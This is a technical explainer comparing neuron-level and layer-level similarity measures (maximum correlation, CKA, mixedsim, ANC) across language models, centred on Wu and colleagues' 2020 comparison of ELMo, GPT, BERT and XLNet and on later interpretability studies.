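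Wu and colleagues turned this ranking into a similarity between layers, which they call neuronsim. They compare with one chosen layer at a time and average over the neurons, which gives the formula above. The version in their appendix has a misprint that puts the maximum over $l'$, the index of the other layer, instead of $k'$, the index of the neurons in that layer. Their main text describes a search over neurons, and the parallel formula for attention heads in the same appendix has the maximum over $k'$. They also tried averaging only the best-matched neurons, in case most of a layer was noise, and saw no major differences.

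Wu and colleagues interpret a high neuronsim as a sign of localised information. Two layers can easily have similar neurons when single neurons carry the information, whereas layers that distribute it over many neurons will have similar neurons only if they distribute it in the same way. This inference is reasonable for two separately trained models but much weaker within one model, where layers share a residual stream and can easily distribute information in the same way. In the extreme case, a layer compared with itself scores 1 no matter how distributed its information is.

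### Rotating and rescaling

Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a second layer that has the same information but distributes it differently across its neurons. The rotated neurons are (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) and (0, −1.41, 1.41, 0). The dot product of the original neuron 1 and the first rotated neuron is 2.83, and both have length 2, so their correlation is 2.83/4 = 0.71. Two of the other three pairs also have a correlation of 0.71, and the third has −0.71. Maximum correlation is therefore 0.71 in both directions, while CKA is still 1.

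Wider layers can lose much more. Suppose the $d$ neurons of $X$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and let $Y = XR$ for a rotation matrix $R$. Then

$$r(x_a,y_b)=R_{ab}$$

so the score from $X$ to $Y$ is the average, over the rows of $R$, of the largest absolute entry. Every row of a rotation matrix has length 1, which means that its largest entry is at least $1/\sqrt d$. A Hadamard rotation reaches this minimum. A Hadamard matrix contains only 1s and −1s, arranged so that all its rows are at right angles to each other, and dividing it by $\sqrt d$ gives a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. With 1,024 neurons, every correlation is 1/32 in absolute value, so the score is about 0.03.

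Nothing has been lost from the layer, since rotating back recovers every activation exactly. A Hadamard rotation is the worst case, but a rotation chosen at random would still bring the score down to about 0.11. (These figures assume that the neurons of $X$ are exactly uncorrelated over the inputs. In real samples they rarely are, and the largest of 1,024 correlations is well above zero by chance alone, as a later section explains.)

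The equal variances matter too. Give one of the 1,024 neurons a standard deviation 100 times that of the others and apply the same Hadamard rotation. Each rotated neuron is now mostly a copy of the large one, and its correlation with it is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+1023}}\approx 0.95$$

The score from $Y$ to $X$ is therefore 0.95. The score from $X$ to $Y$ is about 0.01, because the other 1,023 neurons in $X$ have almost no counterpart in $Y$. Anyone who computed only the score from $Y$ to $X$ would conclude that the two layers matched almost neuron for neuron.

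Rescaling a single neuron has the opposite effect. In the previous section, multiplying one neuron of the square by 10 lowered CKA to 0.71, but maximum correlation stays at 1 because Pearson correlation divides out each neuron's length. Adding an exact copy of a neuron lowered CKA to 0.95 but also leaves maximum correlation at 1 in both directions. A pair of layers can therefore score high on either measure and low on the other, so neither measure is a stricter version of the other.

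### One-to-one and soft matching

One way to stop neurons from sharing a partner is to match them one-to-one. Li and colleagues did this alongside their original procedure, choosing the set of pairs with the largest total correlation. For layers A and B above, this pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, so the average drops from 0.67 to 0.45. The average is the same from A to B as from B to A.

In the image networks, the two procedures mostly agreed on neurons with a good match. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons to represent the same feature. If one network has six neurons for human faces and the other has five, the sixth ends up with an almost unrelated partner. A low one-to-one score can therefore mean either that one network lacks a feature or that both have it but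 use different numbers of neurons for it.

One-to-one matching also has to leave neurons out when the layers differ in width. Soft matching, a method by Khosla and Williams, avoids this by splitting neurons into shares. Every neuron in a layer of width $d_X$ gets a weight of $1/d_X$, every neuron in the other layer gets $1/d_Y$, and the method looks for the best way to assign all the weight on one side to the weight on the other:

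$$\max_{P\ge 0}\;\sum_{a,b}P_{ab}\,r(x_a,y_b)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_b P_{ab}=\frac{1}{d_X},\;\;\sum_a P_{ab}=\frac{1}{d_Y}$$

Suppose the narrower layer has the two neurons of the square, and the wider one has the same two plus a second copy of neuron 1. Each neuron has a weight of 1/2 in the narrow layer and 1/3 in the wide one. Neuron 1 can send all its weight to its two copies. Neuron 2 can send a weight of only 1/3 to its own copy, so the remaining 1/6 must go to a copy of neuron 1, with which it has no correlation. The score is 5/6, or 0.83, whereas maximum correlation gives 1. When the widths are equal, the best assignment is an ordinary one-to-one matching.

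### Comparing languages inside one model

When both activation matrices come from the same layer of the same model, each neuron can be compared with itself, so there is no need to search for its best match. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, compare a multilingual model's activations on English sentences with its activations on translations of those sentences. They correlate each neuron's activations in the two languages and average the absolute values across neurons to get the averaged neuron-wise correlation (ANC). ANC doesn't work between separately trained models, because their neuron numbering is unrelated.

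They proposed ANC after finding a case where CKA was misleading. They trained three versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, that differed only in their normalisation steps. They then fine-tuned each version on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in other languages. All three reached an accuracy of 0.72 in French and between 0.70 and 0.72 in Bulgarian, so what the models had learned in English carried over about equally well.

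CKA between English sentences and their translations was fairly high at all layers in two of the versions. In the third, Normformer, which has extra normalisation inside each layer, it dropped to around zero from layer 6 upwards. A second training run from a different random start gave the same result. The English sentences were still close to their translations in those layers, and for more than half of them, the nearest of 10,000 French sentences was the correct translation. SVCCA and PWCCA gave about 0.5 to 0.8 in those layers, and ANC followed much the same pattern as in the other two versions.

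Del and Fishel suspect that CKA's weighting by variance, or its denominator, is responsible. Their results fit that explanation, since ANC and the CCA variants don't use this weighting and none of them collapsed. The experiment covers only one unusual architecture, but it clearly shows that CKA can be near zero for activations that have a lot in common.

However, ANC does not quite match the argument for it. Del and Fishel argue that a classifier trained on English can work on French if each neuron behaves the same way in both languages. But if a neuron's French activations had a correlation of −1 with its English ones, ANC would count that as perfect agreement, even though the classifier would get the wrong sign. Centring also removes any constant difference between the languages, which the classifier would still receive. ANC therefore measures shared variation and can overstate how well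 a classifier would transfer.

They then applied ANC to nine multilingual models with 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters. In all nine, the similarity between languages rose in the earlier layers and fell in the later ones.

### Predicting one neuron from a whole layer

Regression handles the case where a neuron in one layer corresponds to a combination of neurons in another. In Wu and colleagues' version, mixedsim, they fit each neuron in layer A with the best linear combination of all the neurons in layer B. The neuron's score is the length of the prediction divided by the length of its actual activations. When each neuron's activations are centred, this equals the correlation between the two. Mixedsim averages these scores over the neurons in A, so each neuron counts equally, whereas the regression score in the previous section gives high-variance neurons more weight.

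In the example, B1 = 2A1 + A2, so A's two neurons together predict it perfectly, although its correlation with A1 alone is 0.89. B2 is unrelated to both neurons of A. The mixedsim score for B's neurons is therefore 0.50, and the maximum correlation score is 0.45.

The table compares the measures on layers A and B and on the square and its rotated copy.

| Measure | Possible match for a neuron | A to B | B to A | Square to rotated square |
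|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | The neuron with the same number | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| One-to-one matching | Any neuron not already in use | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Maximum correlation | Any neuron | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Mixedsim | Any linear combination of neurons | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | (compares whole layers) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

If the widths are equal and all the correlations are absolute values, each of the first four measures scores at least as high as the one above it in the table, because it allows every match that the previous one allowed. Wu and colleagues found that mixedsim gave the highest similarities between different models. Part of its lead over maximum correlation is therefore mathematically guaranteed, so the size of the gap is more informative. A small gap means the best single neuron predicts almost as well as the whole layer, while a large one means the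 match is spread over several neurons. Like CCA, mixedsim needs many more inputs than neurons.

Bau and colleagues ranked neurons by maximum correlation and also by how well a regression on another model's whole layer predicted them. Several of the top neurons by maximum correlation mostly tracked a word's position in the sentence, and position explained 92% of the variance in one of them. The regression ranking favoured neurons that depended on which word it was. The researchers concluded that a few neurons can hold the position, while information about the word itself is often distributed over many.

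Li and colleagues also compared networks at a level between single neurons and whole layers, by predicting each neuron in one network from only a few neurons in the other. They concluded that small groups of neurons often span the same subspace in both networks, but with different axes. If so, the rotations between separately trained image networks are mostly within small groups of neurons.

### Which axes a network's design singles out

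A low maximum correlation between two models is surprising only if we would expect their axes to align, and that depends on which part of the transformer the activations come from.

MLP neurons have such a reason, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. We can reorder them without changing the model if we reorder the weights to match. In many current models, an MLP neuron's activation is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear function of the residual stream. If we multiply that linear function by 10, or by −1, and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number, the model's output stays the same. Maximum correlation ignores exactly these changes of order, scale and sign, but CKA changes when we rescale a neuron.

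In the residual stream, by contrast, a rotation need not affect the output, as the first section explained. Such a rotation changes maximum correlation but not CKA. Maximum correlation was first used on networks whose neurons have their own nonlinearities, namely the image networks of Li and colleagues and the LSTMs of Bau and colleagues. Those nonlinearities are a reason to expect the axes to line up, but that reason does not hold for the transformer layer outputs to which Wu and colleagues later applied the measure.

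Training may still favour some axes of the residual stream. In a LessWrong post, Caples notes that the stream's dimensions vary widely in scale, which mathematical accounts of the transformer don't predict. According to the post, Anthropic researchers ruled out several causes and were left with the hypothesis that the Adam optimiser is responsible. Adam normalises the update to each weight separately. A rotation would change which numbers it normalises, so the result of training can depend on the axes even though the finished network's computation does not. Adam could thus give certain coordinates a special status in every model, but that wouldn't give coordinate 300 of one model the same content as any particular coordinate of another.

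### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Even with fixed axes, a neuron might not stand for anything in particular. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

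If this is right, maximum correlation could seriously understate how similar two models are. The models could learn the same concepts but combine them into neurons differently, so few neurons would have a close counterpart.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that MLP neurons are cleaner than this. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October, argues that researchers, including its author, misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis about InceptionV1 and the MLP neurons of language models. Each neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its activation. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says these percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts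 as one thing.

Maximum correlation treats both poles of a neuron as one column of numbers, although counting them separately makes sense for interpretation. Suppose a neuron in one model activates at 1 on legal text and −1 on recipes, and a neuron in another activates at 1 on legal text and −1 on sports reports. If the three kinds of text are equally common and both neurons are 0 on all other text, their correlation is only 0.5, even though their positive poles match perfectly.

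A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for the MLP neurons of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those expert blocks on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or a strongly dominant one, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some are polysemantic. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A correlation over all tokens also counts agreement on the other 94%, where the neuron has much less influence on the model.

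inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the same kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of MLP neurons that had to stay active on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons, however, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is a useful correction to the idea that a handful of neurons does the work at each token, but it does not test how many jobs each neuron has.

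Anthropic's more recent work examines how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. The finding is about single occasions, so it doesn't establish that a neuron has one role across all text.

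Maximum correlation compares when neurons are active and ignores the vectors they add. Two neurons with the same pattern of activity would have a correlation of 1 even if one promoted "John" and the other promoted a comma.

There is also practical evidence that single MLP neurons carry usable information. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders.

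None of these results shows that the coordinates of the residual stream are meaningful. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is correct, maximum correlation is a sensible measure for MLP neurons, but a low score between the residual streams of two separately trained models would be normal even if they held the same information.

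Even MLP neurons that are easy to interpret need not match between models. Cammarata found that smaller image networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. Suppose 1% of inputs contain a car, and a small network's car neuron has activation 1 on those inputs and 0 on the rest. A larger network has ten car neurons, each with activation 1 on a different tenth of the car inputs and 0 elsewhere. The correlation between the general neuron and any specific one is only about 0.31, but regression would recover their relationship, since the ten specific neurons add up exactly to the general one. Gurnee and colleagues' work on "universal neurons", described in a later section, examines whether separately trained language models have MLP neurons that match one to one.

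## A comparison of ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet with both measures

At the July 2020 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wu and colleagues presented a comparison of ten language models that applied both measures to the same activations. Linear CKA was fairly high between many layers of different models, but maximum neuron correlation was high only between layers of the same model. They concluded that different architectures may have similar representations but different individual neurons. This conclusion fits the scores, but several different relationships between two models would produce the same scores.

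### The models and the text

The ten models belong to four families.

| Family | Versions | Design | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | original (2 hidden layers), 4-layer, transformer (6 layers) | Recurrent, apart from the transformer version | Predict the next word and, in a separate network, the previous one |
| GPT | GPT (12 layers), GPT-2 small (12) and medium (24) | Transformer | Predict the next token |
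| BERT | base (12 layers), large (24) | Transformer | Fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides |
| XLNet | base (12 layers), large (24) | Transformer | Predict tokens in a shuffled order |

All ten processed the development set of the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used the same set in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* and gave its size as roughly 44,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues represented each word by its last piece, a rule they took from *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), a probing study of several of the same models. They repeated the comparison on the English Web Treebank and got very similar results.

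### The main results

Wu and colleagues compared every layer with every other layer and plotted the scores as heatmaps, with brighter squares for higher similarity. Under maximum neuron correlation, the heatmap has bright blocks along the diagonal, where layers of the same model are compared, and is dark elsewhere. Under CKA, the same blocks appear, but many squares between different models are also fairly bright. Mixedsim, the regression measure, gave the highest scores between models, and CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA also showed similarity between models, but to a lesser extent. The paper describes these differences by brightness and does not list the scores.

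Models of the same family resembled each other more than models of different families. Under CKA this was clear for BERT-base and BERT-large, and for the original and 4-layer ELMo. Neighbouring layers were also very similar. When two models differed in depth, layers at the same relative depth tended to match best, so the middle of BERT-base resembled the middle of BERT-large. In the base versions of BERT and XLNet, however, Dalvi and colleagues found a much lower CKA between the last two layers than between other neighbouring layers, perhaps because the final layer is specialised for the training objective.

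Lower layers were more alike across architectures than higher ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lower layers being closer to the input, which is the same words for every model. Layers usually resembled those at a matching depth in other models, but XLNet's lower layers resembled BERT's higher layers. Wu and colleagues suspect that XLNet's shuffled-order objective is the cause, and mention probing results consistent with this, in which BERT needed features from its higher layers to do well on language tasks, while XLNet's lower and middle layers were enough.

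### Untrained models

Wu and colleagues also computed CKA for GPT-2 and XLNet models with random weights. Layers within one untrained model were very similar, which is unsurprising, but different untrained models were also more similar within a family than between families. Training cannot explain this resemblance, so the design of each family must contribute to it.

A likely explanation lies in how CKA works. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary a random starting vector, and in a layer with hundreds of neurons, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other. The Gram matrix therefore has large entries where two rows hold the same token and entries near zero elsewhere. Another untrained model with the same tokeniser has different random vectors but nearly the same Gram matrix, so CKA between the two models is high as long as their later layers mostly pass this information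 upward. Families differ in how they split words and encode position. For example, GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's starting vector, while XLNet handles relative position inside attention. This would make Gram matrices differ more between families than within one. This explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with another observation in the study, that the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of untrained ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that untrained models may transfer information from bottom to top without processing it much.

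Two models can have a high CKA even if they learned nothing in common. But most pairings of a trained model with an untrained one scored low, so the similarity between the higher layers of trained models must come largely from training.

### Family, objective and training data

Models of one family usually share their training data as well as their design. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this confound, which they say was hard to remove because such models are expensive to train. According to Liu and colleagues, all three ELMo versions were trained on the same 800 million tokens of news text. GPT was trained on 800 million tokens of unpublished books, and BERT on those books plus the English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion tokens in total. The similarity among the ELMo models could therefore come from the news text.

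Apart from the other ELMo models, the transformer version of ELMo was most similar to GPT, and less similar to BERT and XLNet. Shared training data cannot explain why it was closer to GPT than to BERT, because neither GPT nor BERT was trained on ELMo's news text. GPT and ELMo share the objective of predicting the next word from the words before it, although ELMo adds a second network that predicts in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues concluded that the objective has a considerable effect.

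Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, ran the controlled experiment that this comparison lacks. They trained transformers with the same architecture, starting weights and text on three objectives: translation, next-token prediction and filling in hidden tokens. They compared the models with PWCCA on all the tokens of 5,000 sentences. Changing the objective altered the representations much more than changing the random starting weights. The translation and hidden-token models were closer to each other than to the next-token model, perhaps because both have access to the whole sentence. This is good evidence that the objective affects whole layers even when the data stay the same.

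The low single-neuron scores between models could occur even if the models were trained on the same data. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Over 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models.

### Why neurons match poorly between models

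A rotation between two models would produce the pattern that Wu and colleagues found, because it would leave CKA at 1 and lower maximum neuron correlation, as in the rotated square. The models would then have "different neurons" only in the sense that they use different axes for the same arrangement of inputs. The high mixedsim scores are what we would expect from an approximate rotation, because a rotation turns each neuron of one model into a linear combination of the other model's neurons.

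de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested how much the axes matter. They recorded the residual streams of 12 models on 627 sentences, averaging over the tokens of each sentence, and compared one model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a copy of itself trained from a different seed. For each neuron they chose the best-correlated neuron in the other model on one part of the sentences and measured the correlation on another part. The average was 0.27. They then rotated one of the models at random, which scrambles its neurons but preserves every distance between sentences, and the average dropped only to 0.25.

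Rotation lowered the score only slightly, but it did so in all 12 pairs, so the original axes have something in common across models. The copy with a different seed scored 0.30, and rotation lowered that score by a similar amount. When de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that best aligned the neurons, the correlation on unseen sentences rose well above that of the original axes in every case. A search over single neurons in the residual stream therefore misses most of what these models share.

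The average of 0.25 after a random rotation is higher than the roughly 0.11 calculated earlier for 1,024 neurons, because that calculation assumed uncorrelated neurons of equal variance. Real layers have some directions with much more variance than others, and a random rotation spreads those directions over many neurons, which then correlate with each other and with their counterparts in the other model. A raw score of 0.25 between two models can thus be no better than the score for random axes. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) controls for this by counting a neuron as universal only if its correlation with another model exceeds the correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's layer by more than 0.5.

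The 2026 experiment included GPT-2 but not ELMo, BERT or XLNet, so applying its results to the older comparison takes some extrapolation. Even so, the dark squares between models in the 2020 heatmap look like poor evidence that the models had learned different things.

### One shared direction could be enough

Rotation is not the only possibility. Suppose two layers of 768 neurons share a single direction that holds 10% of each layer's variance. The other 90% is spread evenly over the remaining 767 directions and is completely unrelated in the two layers. From the formula for CKA in terms of principal directions,

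$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+767\,(0.9/767)^2}\approx 0.90$$

If the shared direction is spread evenly over the neurons, any neuron in one layer has a correlation of 0.10 with any neuron in the other. These two layers score much like a rotated pair, with high CKA and low maximum neuron correlation, although they share only a tenth of their variance.

Mixedsim would be 1 for the rotated pair but only about 0.32 for the pair that shares a single direction, because it is the square root of the share of each neuron's variance that the other layer can predict, which is a tenth in this case. Wu and colleagues found higher similarities between models with mixedsim than with CKA, so a single shared direction cannot fully explain the similarity. It may still have raised some of the CKA scores, but the heatmaps alone don't show by how much.

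### Why neurons match well within a model

The bright blocks in the neuron heatmap may have a simpler cause than localised information. Each sublayer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so neuron 300 after layer 5 is neuron 300 after layer 4 plus an update. Suppose every layer's update is uncorrelated with what is already there and has a quarter of its variance. The correlation between a neuron and the same neuron $k$ layers higher is then

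$$r=1.25^{-k/2}$$

which is 0.89 for neighbouring layers and 0.26 for layers twelve apart. The search for the best match includes the neuron with the same number, so maximum neuron correlation cannot be lower than this. Separately trained models don't copy coordinates from one another, so nothing similar raises their scores.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured correlations between the same residual stream coordinate at successive points in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the stream before every attention and feed-forward sublayer, at the last token of each text. The correlations started above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose in later layers. In BERT and XLNet, Dalvi and colleagues grouped neurons from all layers by the strength of their correlations, and about 95% of the groups contained neurons from the same layer or from adjacent layers.

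Some experimental evidence also suggests that sharing early layers can align neurons in later ones. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, trained one vision network, copied its first blocks into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from a new random initialization. Copying just two blocks significantly raised the correlation between matched neurons. They suggest that the residual stream tends to keep later layers aligned with the axes of the early ones.

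Wu and colleagues didn't test whether residual connections account for most of the bright blocks in the 2020 heatmap, so this explanation remains an inference. If it is correct, the blocks are weak evidence of localised information.

### Attention heads

Wu and colleagues compared attention weights as well as activations. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which separately computes how much weight a word gives to every other word. For each head, they found the most similar head in another layer, using matrix distance, Pearson correlation or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. They also applied CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA to all the heads of a layer together. Models of the same family were again more alike. Between families, single heads often had good counterparts by Jensen–Shannon divergence, while CKA on the full set of heads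 was lower, which is the reverse of the result for neurons. One reason may be that a head's attention weights do not depend on the axes of the residual stream, so rotating the stream and the matrices that read from it would leave those weights unchanged.

### The localisation score

To measure how localised the information in each layer is, Wu and colleagues combined two of their similarities. For a layer $l$, they averaged its maximum neuron correlation with all other layers in all the models, and subtracted its average SVCCA similarity with the same layers:

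$$\mathrm{Loc}(l)=\overline{\mathrm{MaxCorr}}(l)-\overline{\mathrm{SVCCA}}(l)$$

A higher score is supposed to mean that single neurons hold more of the information. The score mostly rose towards the higher layers in all the models, but it fell at first in BERT and XLNet, and again near the top in XLNet. Wu and colleagues connect the rise with Ethayarajh's finding that a word's vectors differ more between contexts in upper layers.

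Subtracting one average from the other is a problem because they are on different scales. Both run from 0 to 1, but a maximum neuron correlation of 0.4 and an SVCCA of 0.4 don't mean the same amount of similarity, so a difference of zero has no clear meaning. Suppose the average maximum neuron correlation and average SVCCA are 0.5 and 0.7 in a lower layer, and 0.4 and 0.5 in a higher layer. The score rises from −0.2 to −0.1 even though the higher layer's neurons match worse. Something like this could well have happened, because higher layers were less similar across architectures, which lowers the average being subtracted.

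The score also depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose there are 100 layers in total, and neuron correlation averages 0.6 within a model and 0.2 between models. A layer in a 24-layer model then averages 0.29, while a layer in a 3-layer model averages 0.21, because it has fewer layers of its own model to match. SVCCA similarity is also higher within a model, which offsets part of this difference, but the contrast between same-model and cross-model pairs is sharper for neuron correlation. Wu and colleagues caution that the low scores of the ELMo models may reflect their shallowness. Residual connections also raise neuron correlation between layers of the same model, even for distributed information. The scores do rise with depth, but this doesn't establish that higher layers store more in single neurons.

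### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular task. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four tasks from the GLUE benchmark. In SST-2, the model classifies whether a film review is positive. In the other three, it is given a pair of texts and determines whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), or whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).

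Wu and colleagues then used CKA to compare each fine-tuned model with the original. The bottom layers stayed similar, and the top layers changed most. In BERT, fine-tuning on SST-2 changed the top layers more than fine-tuning on the other tasks did, perhaps because SST-2 is the only task whose inputs are single sentences. XLNet's top layers became very different from every layer of the models fine-tuned on other tasks. The attention heads also changed most in the top layers. The localisation score of the top layers fell after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues thought this might be because high-level tasks need several neurons, though the problems with the score apply here too.

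Similarity could be lower at the top even if training changed every layer's weights by the same amount, because a layer's activations depend on all the weights below it and the differences may accumulate from layer to layer. Freezing some of the layers during fine-tuning tests more directly where change is needed. The table gives the resulting scores on each task.

| Model | Frozen layers | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
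|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 92.43 | 84.05 | 91.40 | 91.00 |
| BERT | bottom six | 93.00 | 84.00 | 91.80 | 90.71 |
| BERT | top six | 91.97 | 82.53 | 90.13 | 90.61 |
| XLNet | none | 93.92 | 85.97 | 90.35 | 90.55 |
| XLNet | bottom six | 93.92 | 85.64 | 90.99 | 89.02 |
| XLNet | top six | 93.12 | 84.84 | 87.88 | 90.75 |

Freezing BERT's bottom six layers lowered its MNLI score by 0.05 points, whereas freezing the top six lowered it by 1.52. The small gains in the table are weaker evidence. BERT's improvement from 92.43 to 93.00 on SST-2, for example, amounts to five more correct answers on a development set of 872 sentences, and the paper gives only one score per setting.

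Freezing the bottom layers also saves time, because the training signal travels from the output downwards and can stop at the lowest layer that still learns. Wu and colleagues estimate that freezing six layers saves more than half of the computation in this backward pass. Freezing the top layers doesn't give the same saving, because the signal still has to pass through them to reach the layers below.

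XLNet on QQP is the exception. Freezing its bottom six layers lowered the score by 1.53 points, while freezing its top six raised it by 0.20. Yet its top layers changed most during fine-tuning, as measured by CKA, which was also true on the other tasks. So CKA can identify the layers whose activations changed, but those changes may be unnecessary if the other layers can still be trained.

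## What later comparisons of transformers found

Since 2020, researchers have compared layers in vision transformers, fine-tuned models and current large language models, and have matched neurons between models trained from different random initializations. None of the studies below applied both linear CKA and maximum neuron correlation to the same activations, so the 2020 findings that layers were similar and that neurons differed have to be checked separately.

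The CKA scores also vary in reliability, because ordinary linear CKA comes out too high when a study uses few inputs relative to the number of neurons. Debiased CKA, explained in the next section, corrects for this, but most of these studies used the ordinary version.

### Layers within one model

The exception is a study of image classifiers. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used debiased CKA, estimated in small batches, to compare four vision transformers with two ResNets. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each as a token. A ResNet is a convolutional network, whose early layers combine only nearby pixels. The researchers recorded the output of every block and activations at several points inside it, including the MLP neurons.

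The ResNet heatmaps fell into stages, with low similarity between the bottom and the top of the network. The vision transformers were much more uniform, with far more similarity between lower and higher layers. Their heatmaps also had a grid pattern, which probably comes from mixing different recording points, like the checkerboard in the translation models described earlier.

The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, and the upper half resembled the next third. The top third of the transformer was less similar to any ResNet layer. Attention range explains part of the difference between their early layers. When Raghu and colleagues compared selected attention heads from the first transformer block with early ResNet layers, the heads that attended to nearby patches were the most similar, and CKA dropped steadily as the heads' range grew.

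They also tested why distant transformer layers are so alike by training vision transformers in which one block lacked its skip connections, the additions that carry the residual stream past each sublayer. The heatmap then split in two at that block, with very little similarity between the layers before it and the layers after it. Removing the connections from a block in the middle of the network reduced performance by only 4%. This is good causal evidence that much of the similarity within a transformer comes from the residual stream carrying earlier results to later layers. Language transformers have the same connections, so a high CKA between their layers 5 and 20 probably has much the same cause.

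Fine-tuning can split a language model's layers in a similar way. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three relatives of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve language tasks. They computed ordinary CKA on each task's validation examples, representing each example by the vector of the marker token that the model uses for classification.

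Before fine-tuning, similarity between ALBERT's layers declined gradually with distance. After fine-tuning on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the layers formed two groups, roughly the first 10 and the last 14. Layers were similar only to others in their own group, and the later layers no longer resembled any layer of the original model. Nearly all the RoBERTa and ALBERT models had this pattern, but most of the ELECTRA models did not.

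If the later layers are alike, the model should be able to do without some of them. Phang and colleagues tested this by passing an intermediate layer's vector straight to the trained classifier, with no further training. Dropping the top four layers of RoBERTa lowered its score on Yelp reviews only from 96.1 to 95.5. In ELECTRA, dropping almost any number of layers made performance extremely poor. CKA therefore correctly indicated where layers could and could not be dropped.

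Without debiasing, the scores are surely too high, because RTE has 277 validation examples and this version of ALBERT has 1,024 neurons per layer, but that cannot explain the low scores between the two groups. The layers in the later group may also share little besides the answer. For a yes-or-no task, the classification vector probably varies mostly along the direction that separates the two answers, and one shared high-variance direction is enough for a high CKA. Layers that share so little would also pass the truncation test.

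### Layer maps of current language models

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, computed ordinary linear CKA between all pairs of layers in 13 language models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used 512 passages of web text and averaged activations over each passage. Among the pairs that scored at least 0.8, non-neighbouring layers outnumbered neighbouring ones by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9. They concluded that redundancy between layers is not mainly local.

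However, a model with $L$ layers has only $L-1$ neighbouring pairs and $(L-1)(L-2)/2$ non-neighbouring pairs, so the ratio would be large even if distance made no difference. The table gives the counts for seven of the models as shares of the possible pairs.

| Model | Layers | Neighbouring pairs at 0.8 or above | Other pairs at 0.8 or above | Ratio of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 (93%) | 15.9 |
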